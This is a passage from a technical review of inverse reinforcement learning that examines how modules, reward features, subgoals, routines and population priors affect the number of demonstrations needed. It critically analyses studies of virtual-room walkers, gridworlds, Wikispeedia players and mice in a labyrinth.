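Faster planning, like a faster sampler, reduces computing time but not the number of demonstrations needed. For example, an earlier Bayesian algorithm for logistic regression limited the excess log loss to the order of d ln(Bn), where n is the number of decisions and B limits the size of the weights. In the worst case, its computing time grew as B¹⁸n³⁷. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) uses a Gaussian prior, which makes the posterior easier to sample, and reaches a guarantee of the same order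 in time that grows roughly as B³n⁵. Doubling the number of decisions then multiplies the worst-case computing time by about 32 instead of 137 billion, but the guaranteed accuracy for a given number of decisions stays the same apart from constant factors.

Knowing where the rewards are saves data, though perhaps less than one might expect. Suppose an observer knows that exactly one of a module's 121 states carries a reward but not which one. If each state is equally likely beforehand, a result in Lattimore and Hutter's paper implies that finding the right one takes at most ln 121, or 4.8 nats, however long the record is. Learning the reward's size takes about another 2.85 nats over 300 decisions. Most of the saving therefore comes from assuming that only one state carries a reward, rather than from knowing which one.

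### Three reward features without modules

An observer can have few parameters and known reward locations without using modules. For example, the reward for a crossing could be a weighted sum of three features: running into a sphere, avoiding the cubes, and staying on the path. The observer puts a prior on the three weights and uses the Boltzmann likelihood. It computes the Q-values by planning over the whole room, as Ramachandran and Amir do. This is a Bayesian version of the feature-based reward that Abbeel and Ng used in 2004.

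The table compares the three approaches for the virtual room with five spheres, which had 8,160 states when only the spheres vanished.

| | Full-reward inference | Three features with joint planning | Modular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown rewards or weights | 8,160 | 3 | 3 |
| Observer fixes reward locations beforehand | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planning covers | The whole room | The whole room | One module at a time |
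| Planning happens | For every candidate reward | For every candidate set of weights | Once per module |

The feature model has as few unknown parameters as the modular one, so their number is no reason to expect it to need more demonstrations. Its Q-values also reflect how the walker will later trade spheres against cubes, which separately planned tables leave out.

Its disadvantage is the computation that planning requires, which is manageable in a room of this size. With eight possible steps in each of 8,160 states, one round of value iteration updates about 65,000 Q-values. If the weights sum to one, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 contains 5,151 sets of weights. Running 100 rounds for every set would take about 34 billion updates, which an ordinary computer could finish in minutes. The observer would have to repeat this for every new layout, whereas the modular tables can be reused. Modules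 become necessary when there are too many objects to plan for jointly.

This argument is compatible with Lazzati and colleagues' theorem, in which the number of expert samples grows with the number of states even when known features describe the reward. The theorem covers every optimal expert, including one who is indifferent between all actions and breaks ties differently in each state. An observer can discover those choices only by seeing each state. Under the Boltzmann likelihood, however, the weights fix the probability of every action in every state, so a decision in one part of the room helps predict decisions in another.

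A modular method differs from full-reward inference in the number of unknowns, the knowledge of reward locations and the planning. If the modular method needs fewer demonstrations, an experimenter would also have to test the feature model to tell how much of the reduction comes from the modules.

### Thin data on a grid

A simulation in *Gridworld navigation*, from the software package econirl, is similar to the feature model, though it did not test Bayesian IRL. The package includes IRL methods and related methods from economics. In each of three replications, 500 simulated agents started in one corner of an eight-by-eight grid and headed for the opposite corner. Each agent made 20 decisions, for a total of 10,000 per replication, but few or none came from squares away from the usual routes. The reward had three weights: a penalty of 0.1 per step, a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal and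 a small penalty for distance from it.

econirl's *Simulation Studies* explains that the error score measures how far the estimated action probabilities are from the true ones. A method called NFXP, which estimates the three weights by maximum likelihood and plans over the whole grid, had an error of 0.0004. CCP, another economists' method, scored 0.0081. The four IRL methods did much worse, with errors from 0.22 to 0.62.

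The number of parameters alone cannot explain this gap. One of the four, MCE-IRL, used the same three features as NFXP and still had an error of 0.36. It never met its convergence test, and in one replication its policy collapsed. At least part of its error probably came from the search for the weights rather than a shortage of data.

The study also shows that a method can predict well without separating the weights. The distance weight affects choices because a step towards the goal reduces the distance penalties that follow, but the effect is slight because the penalty is never more than about 0.09. According to econirl, the step and distance penalties cancel out of every choice because they are the same for all actions in a given square, but this is true only of the immediate reward.

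Potential-based shaping makes the step penalty impossible to separate from the goal bonus. If the agents collect the bonus once and have a γ of 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 per step has exactly the same effect on their choices as raising the goal bonus by 0.9. Even with unlimited data from this grid, NFXP could not distinguish agents who dislike walking from agents who want the goal a little more.

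## What happened when the two approaches were compared?

If the reasoning about parameters is right, an observer should need far fewer demonstrations to find three weights than to find a separate reward for every state. Two studies tested parts of this prediction. In 2013, Rothkopf and Ballard checked whether their modular method could recover known weights from simulated walks, but did not run another method on the same walks. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues compared their modular method with Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian one, first in a simulation and then on the recordings of people in the virtual room.

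### A simulated walker with known weights

Rothkopf and Ballard chose a set of weights, had an avatar learn to walk down the pavement using those weights, and recorded its decisions. They estimated the weights from those decisions by maximum likelihood and compared the estimates with the original weights. They then gave the estimated weights to a new avatar, started it from the same place, and compared the two avatars' routes.

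Changing the weights visibly changed how the avatar walked. With weights of 0.5 for targets, 0.3 for obstacles and 0.2 for the path, it kept to the pavement, collected targets and went around obstacles. With all the weight on targets, it left the pavement and walked through obstacles. When only avoiding obstacles carried any weight, it wandered off towards the corners, and its routes varied widely from run to run.

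The researchers tried every combination of weights in steps of 0.1, which makes 66 combinations, and ran 100 simulations of each with different arrangements of objects. They measured accuracy by the *root-mean-square (RMS) error*, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the estimated and true weights. Plain maximum likelihood had an error of about 0.1 for most combinations and never more than 0.3. With the L1 penalty, the error was below 0.15 for almost all combinations. It was below 0.08 when the avatar ignored either targets or obstacles, so the method could detect that a module was not being used.

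For comparison, an observer who had seen no demonstrations and always guessed equal weights would have an RMS error of about 0.27 over the same 66 combinations.

Two avatars with identical weights could take quite different routes, especially when avoiding obstacles had the highest weight, yet the estimated weights were still close to the true ones. Comparing routes instead of weights would therefore have given a different impression of the method's accuracy. Because the same goals can produce very different routes, Rothkopf and Ballard argue against models that describe only a walker's average route.

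The researchers also varied the number of targets or obstacles from 10 to 100 and found that the estimates were well off with fewer than about 20. They explain that with so few objects, the avatar visits only a small part of the module's state space. This fits the earlier formula for Fisher information, since a decision made far from any object gives little information about how much the walker cares about objects. The demonstrations therefore need to include enough encounters with objects as well as enough decisions.

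Errors in measuring the avatar's position did much less harm. At the highest noise level, the program always shifted the recorded state to a neighbouring one when an object was far away, and about 9% of the time when the object was very close. The weight estimates still had only small errors, partly because Q-values hardly differ between neighbouring states far from an object.

In all these tests, the observer used the same modules, states and reward locations as the avatar. The simulations therefore show how well the method recovers weights when its assumptions are true.

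### An error of 0.02 or 0.14?

The error after a single run of 40 metres, or 300 decisions, bears most directly on how much data is needed. Rothkopf and Ballard report an RMS error of 0.02 in their text, but they describe the quantity as a mean squared error in the caption of the corresponding graph. If the caption is right, the RMS error is the square root of 0.02, or about 0.14.

The larger figure is more plausible because it is close to the other errors in the paper, whereas 0.02 would be several times smaller than most of them. To reach 0.02 with 300 decisions, each would have to provide about 8 units of Fisher information, 33 times as much as in the earlier calculation. Even if the avatar were completely undecided at every step, the modules would have to favour opposite actions with an ηΔQ of nearly 6 each time. Such strong, evenly balanced conflicts are unlikely to occur at all 300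 decisions.

This point about the caption changes the data requirement by a factor of 50. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, an observer with an error of 0.14 after one run would need 50 runs, or 15,000 decisions, to reduce it to 0.02.

The difference in error also affects how much an observer can learn about a walker from one run. Suppose the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the errors are roughly normal and similar in size for each weight. With an RMS error of 0.14, the observer would wrongly conclude that the path matters more than the obstacles about a third of the time. With an error of 0.02, the observer would almost never make this mistake.

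Neither figure shows a saving over full-reward inference, because Rothkopf and Ballard had no result from another method to set beside it.

### The gridworld comparison

Zhang and colleagues ran both methods in a two-dimensional gridworld that resembled the virtual room. With enough data, their modular method recovered the true rewards and discount factors accurately. It also needed "significantly less data samples" than the Bayesian method to predict behaviour well. Adding the L1 penalty reduced this requirement further when some candidate modules were irrelevant to the task.

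This is the most direct evidence in the two studies that modules reduce the number of demonstrations needed. In the article, the researchers describe the reduction only in words, and "significantly less" could mean half as much data or a hundredth. The measurements are in a supplementary appendix.

The researchers suggest that the modular method needed less data because its state space was smaller, though they say only "presumably". Its smaller number of unknown rewards could explain the difference just as well. The simulated agent also suited the modular method because it had a true reward and discount factor for each module. The Bayesian method assumed a single fixed discount factor, so it might not have been able to match the agent's choices exactly, however much data it had.

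### Predicting people's steps

The experiment with people was a harder test because nobody knows whether people use these modules. The path was also curved, which Zhang and colleagues found much harder for both people and programs than the straight pavement used in 2013.

The 25 walkers were undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin who did not know the purpose of the experiment. The room held 12 spheres and 12 cubes. A fanfare sounded when a walker hit a sphere they were supposed to collect, a buzzer when they hit a cube they were supposed to avoid, and a soft pop when the object was irrelevant to their instructions. The path and the objects changed from one crossing to the next. Everyone received the instructions in the same order, so practice could have affected the later crossings. Another experiment in the same environment varied the order and showed no obvious effect.

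For each person and instruction, the researchers fitted a model to three crossings and used it to predict the fourth, repeating this until each crossing had been the test. A crossing typically supplied about 100 decisions, so each fit used about 300, as many as one run of the simulated avatar supplied. But a walker needs only about 20 steps to cross a room of this size, so several recorded decisions probably came from the same step. The 300 decisions may therefore contain much less information than 300 separate choices would.

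To score a model, Zhang and colleagues placed it in each state the person had been in and measured the angle between the direction it chose and the direction the person took. The model could choose among 16 directions, 22.5 degrees apart. A model that chose at random would be off by about 90 degrees on average.

They tested six models:

- The full modular model had a fitted reward and a fitted discount factor for each module.
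- Three other modular models had fitted rewards but a fixed discount factor γ of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99.
- A unit-reward model had fitted discount factors, but its rewards came from the instructions. If the instructions were to follow the path and avoid the cubes, for instance, the path was worth +1, a cube −1 and a sphere 0.
- The Bayesian model had no modules and a fixed discount factor.

The table gives the average error in degrees.

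| Model | Path only | Path and cubes | Path and spheres | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, no modules | 53.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Modular, γ = 0.1 | 31.7 | 39.4 | 36.2 | 41.4 |
| Modular, γ = 0.5 | 21.5 | 36.0 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Modular, γ = 0.99 | 18.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 31.6 |
| Modular, unit rewards | 17.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Full modular | 17.9 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.7 |

Averaged over the four instructions, the Bayesian model was wrong by about 55 degrees and the full modular model by about 25. The standard errors are between 2.0 and 2.7 degrees for the Bayesian model and at most 1.5 for the others, so the gap between the Bayesian and modular models is far too large to be chance.

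The fitted discount factors explain little of this gap. A modular model with a fixed γ of 0.99 had an average error of 26.5 degrees, which closes about 95% of the gap. Even with a γ of 0.1, which gives almost no weight to anything more than a step or two away, a modular model did better than the Bayesian one under every instruction.

The fitted rewards do not explain it either. The unit-reward model had an average error of about 26.3 degrees, although it learned nothing about rewards from the walkers. Under the path-only instruction, it was ahead of the full model by 0.3 degrees, well within the margin of error, although Zhang and colleagues state that the full model outperformed all the others. The full model's clearest lead over unit rewards was 3 degrees, when people were collecting spheres.

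The tie in the path-only condition is not surprising, because if only the path has value and the model always takes the direction with the highest Q-value, the size of the path's reward does not affect its choice. The full model could also give some value to the spheres and cubes, but this extra freedom did not improve its predictions.

So a model can predict people's steps about as well with rewards taken from the instructions as with rewards inferred from their behaviour. The low angular errors are therefore good evidence for the general form of the modular model but weak evidence that the inferred rewards are accurate. The random benchmark of 90 degrees is also very easy to beat. People following a path usually walk along it, so a program that always headed for the next stretch of path might do well without modelling what the walker values.

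### Spheres collected and cubes hit

The second measure depended more on what people valued. Zhang and colleagues let each model cross the room by itself and counted the spheres it collected and the cubes it hit. The full modular model's counts were closest to the human counts across the four instructions. The counts for the unit-reward model and the models with a γ of 0.1 or 0.5 changed in the right direction with the instructions, but were less accurate.

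The Bayesian model did badly on this measure too. So did the modular model with a γ of 0.99, although it had been the best of the three fixed-discount models at predicting single steps. The number of objects these two models hit did not change with the instructions as it did for people.

The formula for the model's Q-values suggests why. With a γ of 0.99, moving one step closer to a sphere adds about 0.0099 to that sphere's value if it is nearby and about 0.0090 if it is ten steps away. Distant spheres therefore affect the model's direction almost as much as near ones, and the effects of spheres on opposite sides of the room tend to cancel out. As a result, a sphere within reach does little to turn the model aside. This fault barely affects the average angle because the walker is just following the path on most steps.

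The inferred rewards also changed sensibly with the instructions. Cubes mattered more when walkers were told to avoid them, and spheres mattered more when walkers were told to collect them. The path had a relatively high reward throughout. Walkers still gave cubes some weight when cubes were irrelevant, and the recordings show walkers leaving the path to go around the cubes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is a habit carried over from real obstacles. These patterns are better evidence than the angular errors that the rewards reflect something about the walkers, because the fitting program was not given the instructions.

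### Combining rewards from two tasks

If the modules are separate, the sphere reward estimated from a person's behavior in one task should also hold in another. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took each person's sphere reward from the path-and-spheres task and cube reward from the path-and-cubes task, and averaged the path rewards from the two tasks. They rescaled these rewards and compared them with those fitted directly to the task with the path, spheres and cubes together. They combined the discount factors in a similar way.

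| | Combined from the two simpler tasks | Fitted to the three-part task |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere reward | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| Cube reward (size) | 0.415 | 0.422 |
| Path reward | 0.408 | 0.398 |
| Sphere discount factor | 0.773 | 0.768 |
| Cube discount factor | 0.689 | 0.679 |
| Path discount factor | 0.928 | 0.936 |

The values for modules that were part of the instructions agreed closely from task to task. The object counts are consistent with this, since the instruction to avoid cubes hardly changed how many spheres people collected. The values for irrelevant objects were not stable across tasks.

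However, these are averages over 25 people, and they could match even if individuals' rewards differed between tasks. For example, if one person's sphere reward rose from 0.05 in the simpler task to 0.30 in the three-part one, and another person's fell from 0.30 to 0.05, their average would be the same in both tasks. The standard errors imply that sphere rewards in the three-part task had a standard deviation of about 0.085 across people, nearly half the average, so individual rewards could have differed considerably between tasks without changing the average.

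A stricter test would use each person's combined values to predict that person's walk in the three-part task. If the predictions were as good as those from a direct fit, researchers could need much less data. To study ten optional goals, they could record people pursuing each goal separately, which takes ten sets of crossings, instead of recording all 1,024 combinations.

### Was the Bayesian baseline a fair one?

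Zhang and colleagues present the 30-degree gap as strong support for modules. They attribute it to the Bayesian method having to approximate a complex, high-dimensional state space with limited data. That explanation combines two separate problems, since more demonstrations would help with a shortage of data but would not repair a poor approximation.

The researchers divided the room into squares 0.572 metres wide, which gives about 195 squares. The 12 spheres and 12 cubes can each be present or gone, so there are almost 17 million combinations of objects and more than three billion joint states. No version of PolicyWalk can plan over that many, so the baseline must have used an approximation that left out a great deal. Its predictions could have been poor for that reason, even with many more recordings of each person.

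The new layouts may have put the baseline at a further disadvantage if its rewards were tied to particular places on the floor, since those rewards would not carry over when the objects moved. Predicting behaviour in a new layout is a fair test of a model, but a failure could come from how the model describes the room rather than from too few demonstrations. The details of the baseline are in another appendix, so the article alone does not show whether its rewards were tied to places.

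The sampler could also have stopped too early. Bajgar and colleagues say the main drawback of Bayesian IRL, compared with other methods, is that it scales poorly to high-dimensional problems. Testing a model on every crossing, as this experiment did, takes 400 separate fits. Drawing a thousand independent samples for each fit would take about three years of computing at the speed Bajgar and colleagues measured for PolicyWalk on a grid of 144 states. Zhang and colleagues do not state in the article how long they ran their sampler.

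Better Bayesian methods already existed in 2018. How and Michini had published a faster version of the 2007 method six years earlier. Zhang and colleagues also cite a hierarchical Bayesian method by Choi and Kim that had handled a task with 20,518 states, when most Bayesian experiments used no more than 1,000. Neither method would have handled three billion states, but either would have been a stronger baseline.

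The modular approach also had a small advantage in tuning. The researchers chose the square size that gave the best results, although they report that any size between 0.3 and 0.9 metres worked about equally well.

The study also did not test the feature-based model described earlier, which has three weights but plans over the whole room. If that model had also been wrong by about 25 degrees, the small number of unknowns and the known reward locations would explain the modular model's accuracy. A much larger error would be evidence that the modules themselves helped. Exact joint planning is impossible with 24 objects, but planning over only the nearest few would be manageable.

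The experiment with people also used only one amount of data, three crossings. The modular models predicted better from that amount, but the experiment does not show how many crossings the Bayesian model would have needed to predict as well, or whether it ever would. Fitting each model to one, two and then three crossings would show whether the Bayesian model's errors were still falling.

Later claims about data savings do not fill this gap, because they concern other kinds of structure. *Masked IRL* combines demonstrations with instructions in ordinary language. A large language model uses the instructions to identify which parts of the state are relevant, and the inferred reward must not depend on the rest. In simulation and on a real robot, the method did up to 15% better than earlier methods that also use language, with up to 4.7 times less data. This saving comes from knowing which parts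 of the state are irrelevant, and the earlier methods were not versions of Ramachandran and Amir's.

Another team could make the missing comparisons without recruiting new walkers, because Zhang and colleagues have made their recordings public. The team could fit a feature-based Bayesian model to different numbers of the same crossings.

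## Does assuming subgoals or planned routines also save data?

Modules operate at the same time, so the path, the cubes and the spheres can all influence a single step. An observer can also divide behaviour over time, by assuming that the walker heads first for one sphere, then another and finally the green disk. Each destination is a *subgoal*.

Assuming subgoals could save data for the same reason as assuming that only one of a module's states carries a reward. On a grid of 400 squares, learning where one subgoal lies adds at most ln 400, or about 6 nats, to the observer's total log loss, so three subgoals add at most 18 nats. Learning a separate reward for every square would usually add far more. But the observer must also learn which subgoal each decision served.

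### Sorting decisions into groups

Michini and How proposed a way to infer both at once in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012). (Their faster version of PolicyWalk, from the same year, is a separate method.) In their subgoal model, each subgoal gives a single square a positive reward and every other square zero. The walker picks one subgoal for each decision, and the Boltzmann likelihood then gives the probability of each possible step.

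The observer does not know how many subgoals there are, and so needs a prior over all the ways of sorting the decisions into groups. Michini and How use the *Chinese restaurant process*, named after a story about customers who enter a restaurant one by one. Each customer either joins an occupied table, with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. In the method, the customers are decisions, and each table is a group of decisions with its own subgoal. The probabilities for decision number i are

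P(join a group of c decisions) = c / (i − 1 + κ)

P(start a new group) = κ / (i − 1 + κ)

where κ is a constant that the observer chooses. The number of groups can grow with the record, but it grows slowly. When κ is 1, 20 decisions form 3.6 groups on average and 300 decisions form about 6.3. Statisticians call such a model *nonparametric*, which means that nobody fixes the number of parameters beforehand.

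Suppose the observer has put nine decisions into one group, whose subgoal is the green disk, and the walker then steps directly away from the disk. If κ is 1, the prior probability that the tenth decision belongs to the disk's group is 0.9, and the prior probability that it starts a new group is 0.1. The walker has eight possible steps and takes the one straight towards the subgoal with probability 0.5. The probability falls to 0.15, 0.05 and 0.04 for steps progressively further off course on each side, and to 0.02 for a step straight back.

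If a new subgoal is equally likely to lie in any of the eight directions, the average probability of the observed step is 1/8, or 0.125. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for the disk and 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125 for a new subgoal. The probability of a new subgoal is about 0.41, so the step may well have been a slip. More steps in the same direction soon leave little doubt that there is a new subgoal, because a single one can explain all of them.

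| Steps back in a row | Odds of one new subgoal against a series of slips |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 25 |

A smaller κ makes the observer slower to add subgoals. Setting it to 0.1 divides all these odds by ten, so a new subgoal becomes the better explanation after four steps back instead of two.

A long record can be sorted in too many ways to check them all, so the program samples them. It repeatedly redraws each decision's group, given the current subgoals, and then each group's subgoal, given its decisions. Michini and How allow only squares the demonstrator visited to be subgoals, so the program can plan once for each visited square before sampling begins, much as the modular method plans once for each module.

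### Equal accuracy from the same record

Michini and How tested the method on a grid of 400 squares, always with a fixed set of demonstrations. In one test they compared it with Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method and two others, using five demonstrations of 15 decisions each. The true reward was a weighted sum of six distances, which suited the older methods better than the subgoal model. All the methods ended up with the same number of wrong predictions. The methods were predicting the same 75 decisions they had learned from, so the test does not show how well they would predict new ones.

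The subgoal method took about 20 seconds in total, compared with about five and a half minutes for the Bayesian method. The subgoal method spent 15.3 seconds planning beforehand, then needed about 20 rounds of sampling at 0.21 seconds each. The Bayesian method needed about 100 rounds at 3.27 seconds each. The researchers warn that they had not optimised the programs.

In another test, the demonstrator left a square, visited three others in turn and came back to the start. The subgoal method found all four destinations, while the errors of the three older methods never settled at a low level. If rewards depend only on the square and never change, an agent that is free to stand still can do at least as well by stopping on the best square of the loop as by going round again. The older methods assume rewards of this kind, so no number of recorded loops would lead them to a reward that makes the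 loop the only sensible choice.

### Taking account of place and time

Finding the subgoals is not enough to predict the next step. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) point out that the Chinese restaurant process ignores where and when a decision happened. So when the walker reaches a new square, the observer can guess the current subgoal only from the sizes of the groups.

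This can waste most of the data that the subgoals save. Suppose a record of 300 decisions contains three subgoals with 100 decisions each. An observer who knows all three perfectly will still give each a probability of one third at every square. Where the subgoals require different steps, the observer loses up to ln 3, or 1.1 nats, per decision, for a total of up to 330 nats over the whole record. An observer who assumes that the walker pursues each subgoal for one unbroken stretch only has to learn the two moments when the subgoal changed, which takes about 2 ln 300, or 11 nats.

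Šošić and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a distance-dependent version. Each decision links either to itself or to another decision, and links between closer decisions are more probable. Decisions connected by links share a subgoal. One form of the model measures distance in time and suits walkers whose aims change. The other links squares instead of decisions and measures distance by the number of steps between them. It gives every square a subgoal, including squares that nobody visited, so the observer can make predictions there too.

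They also change the likelihood. In the room with one sphere, a walker with an η of 2 took the better of two steps 58% of the time. If the sphere were ten steps further away, both Q-values would be about a third as large and the figure would fall to 53%. The Boltzmann likelihood thus treats someone heading for a distant subgoal as almost aimless, which biases the observer towards subgoals near the end of the recorded route. Šošić and colleagues rescale the Q-values in each state to run from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best:

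rescaled Q = (Q − lowest Q) / (highest Q − lowest Q)

The walker then takes the better of the two steps 88% of the time at either distance. The drawback is that distance no longer affects how decisively the walker chooses, and Zhang and colleagues used that effect to estimate discount factors.

Šošić and colleagues varied the amount of demonstration data. They generated random tasks with 100 states and 10 actions, assigned rewards to some states, and recorded runs of 10 decisions by an expert who chose the best action 90% of the time. They then measured how much true reward each method's policy lost with different numbers of runs, averaging over 100 repetitions.

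When only a few states carried rewards, the subgoal methods did significantly better than the others and needed very little data to find a good policy. When many states carried rewards, the original subgoal method did much worse. The new one still did best, which Šošić and colleagues attribute to its use of spatial information during inference. Adding the same information after finding the subgoals helped less.

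These results are good evidence that assuming subgoals saves data when rewards are sparse. The comparison included two IRL methods that each return a single reward function and a Bayesian method that predicts actions without inferring any reward. It did not include Ramachandran and Amir's method, so it does not show a saving over that method. The researchers present the results as curves and do not state how many times more data the other methods needed.

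They also guided a robot arm by hand through eight tasks and compared the two subgoal methods on these recordings. The version that uses time located the subgoals with over 70% less error, on average, than the original, a gain in accuracy from the same data. In a further simulation, the expert supplied decisions where the program's predictions were least certain, and the program learned from fewer decisions than when they were requested at random. This reduction came from choosing the data well, which required a posterior.

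### A driver with routines

People can also divide up a task when they plan it. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone who crosses a city on foot or by taxi because these have worked before, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. An observer who assumes that people compare every possible action may conclude that this person enjoys sitting in taxis.

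In this model, the person chooses among single actions and ready-made routines, called *options*, and the Boltzmann likelihood applies to that choice. A chosen routine determines the following steps until it ends. Suppose a detour takes four steps, and someone planning step by step would take each with probability 0.2. The detour then has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. If a single routine covers the detour and the person chooses it with probability 0.2, the detour has a probability of 0.2 and is no longer surprising.

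Assuming that steps belong to planned routines can increase the number of demonstrations needed. The steps in a routine result from one choice, so together they may provide little more information than a single decision. A record of 300 steps made up of five-step routines contains 60 choices. If all choices are equally informative, the standard error of a weight would be about 2.2 times as large as with 300 separate decisions. The ordinary Bayesian method treats all 300 steps as separate decisions and therefore understates the uncertainty.

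Cundy and Filan demonstrate the problem with a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares. Each move carries a penalty of 1, except for moves into up to five penalty-free squares, which the observer has to identify. They count about 6.7 million possible reward functions, which seems to include the same squares listed in different orders, since there are only 68,406 different sets. The driver has routines for reaching squares next to some of the pick-up points, so it may go to the neighbouring square first on its way to one of these points.

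The researchers varied the number of trajectories up to five. As the number rose, the true reward kept a high probability under a model that included the routines. Under the ordinary Bayesian model it became steadily less probable, because every detour counted as evidence of free squares that did not exist.

The result also held when the observer did not know the routines. Cundy and Filan considered every set of up to three routines, with 16 possible destinations, and inferred the set along with the reward. After five trajectories, the true reward had a probability of 0.55 under this model and less than 0.03 under the ordinary one. This model had more unknowns than the ordinary one, so its advantage came from describing the driver correctly. The simulated driver had routines of the assumed kind, and the researchers did not test the model on a driver without routines.

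### Guessing where a Wikipedia reader is going

Cundy and Filan tested the approach on human behavior using records of Wikispeedia, a game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking on links. They tried to predict a player's target from the first few clicks. They assumed that players have routines for reaching well-known pages, such as those on the United States or Europe. They chose the number of routines with which the model best explained half of the games, which was around 150.

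On the other half of the games, the model had to distinguish the true target from a random page the same number of clicks away, so guessing would be right half the time. The ordinary Bayesian model was right 62% of the time on average, and adding routines raised this modestly to 66%. A model with hand-made features of the articles' text did better still. The comparison used a fixed set of games.

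The researchers left out games in which a player used the back button, because the best next click would then depend on earlier pages. This removed many of the cases in which players noticed a mistake and changed their plan, and a theory of human planning should explain those cases.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) models people who plan a limited way ahead, act, and then plan again. Its program extends its guesses about a person's plan after each action, so it avoids computing Q-values for every state. This mainly saved computation compared with Bayesian IRL. The model can also explain failed plans and backtracking, which makes it a better description of the agent, but again the paper did not measure a saving in demonstrations.

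The exact calculation for routines is slow for a different reason. The observer sees the steps but not where one routine ends and the next begins, and a run of 20 steps can be divided into consecutive pieces in 524,288 ways. Cundy and Filan have to sum the probabilities of all the divisions that the available routines allow, and they consider the method impractical for long records without better algorithms.

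### Demonstrating only the hard part

An expert who knows the subgoals can name them. In Pan and Shen (2018), *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person gives one or two full demonstrations and marks the states that every successful run must pass through, such as a doorway between two rooms. The program infers a reward and attempts each part of the task. If it fails to reach the next subgoal within a set number of steps, the expert demonstrates that part again and the program updates the reward. The program also learns from its failed attempts.

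Repeating only the difficult part of a demonstration could save data. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the program has trouble only with a six-step stretch around a doorway. One full demonstration and four repeats of that stretch take 44 steps, compared with 100 for five full demonstrations.

Pan and Shen varied the number of demonstrated steps on three grids, the largest 32 squares wide, and in a parking simulation with about 5,000 states. They measured how many steps the program then took to complete a test task. Their method needed "only a fraction" of the demonstration data that an ordinary method, maximum entropy IRL, needed, but they plot the results as curves and don't give the fraction as a number. Maximum entropy IRL returns a single reward function, so these experiments don't compare their method with Bayesian IRL.

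Training may also explain part of the difference. All the methods ran for the same number of iterations, and Pan and Shen suggest that the ordinary method did worse because it had more data to learn from and may have needed more iterations. If so, its curve overstates how many demonstrations it needed. The comparison with an interactive version without subgoals is more informative, because the expert also responded to failures in that version but demonstrated the whole task each time. The version with subgoals reached similar performance with fewer demonstrated steps.

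The choice of subgoals also mattered. Randomly picked subgoals worked on the smallest grid but not on the next one. People chose the real subgoals, but a shortest-path program generated the demonstrations, so the experiments do not measure how much effort the method would save a human expert. The method also depends on places that every good route must cross. The virtual room has no doorway in the middle, and a walker can collect its spheres in many different orders.

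### Rewards that change over time

Animals' goals also change. Ashwood and colleagues (2022) model an animal's reward as a combination of a few maps of its surroundings, one of which might represent the way to water, with weights that change smoothly over time. As Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, this method has to plan again for every time step. It also has to estimate a weight for each map at each step, so two maps and 500 steps give 1,000 unknown weights, although the smoothness assumption keeps each map's weight from changing much from one step to the next.

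A changing reward is also harder to identify because, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, ambiguity can arise at every time step. In Cao and colleagues' formula, the observer can choose one number freely for each state. If the reward may change after every decision, the observer can choose a new set each time. For a grid of nine squares and a run of 20 decisions, that makes 180 free numbers instead of nine.

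The 2025 paper handles this by favoring explanations with the fewest reward switches, or ones in which the rewards at different times share a few features. It gives an efficient algorithm for finding the explanation with the fewest switches. When several explanations fit the demonstrations equally well, however, the choice between them depends only on this preference.

Other models assume that one reward holds for a while and then another replaces it. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015) call such rewards *locally consistent*. In the simplest models, the chance of switching rewards depends only on the present one. That assumption would not fit a mouse that looks for water when enough time has passed since its last drink. Sheng and colleagues use a small neural network that keeps a summary of the run so far and estimates which of several rewards the animal is pursuing at each step.

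The researchers tested the model on recordings of ten thirsty mice, which spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. One location supplied water, but at most once every 90 seconds. The model found three patterns that the researchers interpret as seeking water, going home and exploring. On recordings it had not been trained on, its average log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, an earlier switching model. If these are averages per decision, the model typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, and SWIRL gave it about 48%.

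Even this small gain may be overstated. In the labyrinth experiment, the network estimates which reward is active from the location and the current action. If the score used those estimates, the network had already received the action it was supposed to predict.

Sheng and colleagues compared the models on a large, fixed amount of data, both for the mice and for a simulated agent that grows frustrated at barriers and gives up. The labyrinth recordings contain 119,000 decisions, and the simulation used 1,024 trajectories on a grid of only 25 squares. Their type of network has about 50,000 parameters, so a model with a single reward might well predict better from a short recording.

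## Can lessons from other people or tasks replace demonstrations?

Modules, features and subgoals all come from the observer's own ideas about the task. Recordings of other people also provide information about a new walker, since people who cross the same room under the same instruction probably want similar things. A *hierarchical* Bayesian model is a compromise between pooling everyone's demonstrations, which describes only an average walker, and starting afresh with each person. It gives each person a separate reward but assumes that these rewards come from one population, whose average and spread the observer infers along with the individual rewards.

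### What a population is worth

Suppose one trial measures a walker's sphere weight with a variance of 0.12, which took about 33 decisions in the earlier Fisher information calculation. Suppose also that the observer knows from many earlier recordings that people's sphere weights average 0.3 with a variance of 0.01, so about two thirds of people are within 0.1 of the average.

Measured as one divided by the variance, the trial supplies about 8.3 units of information and the population supplies 100, so knowing the population is worth 12 trials of a new person. After n trials, the posterior mean is

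(12 × population average + n × average of the walker's own trials) / (12 + n)

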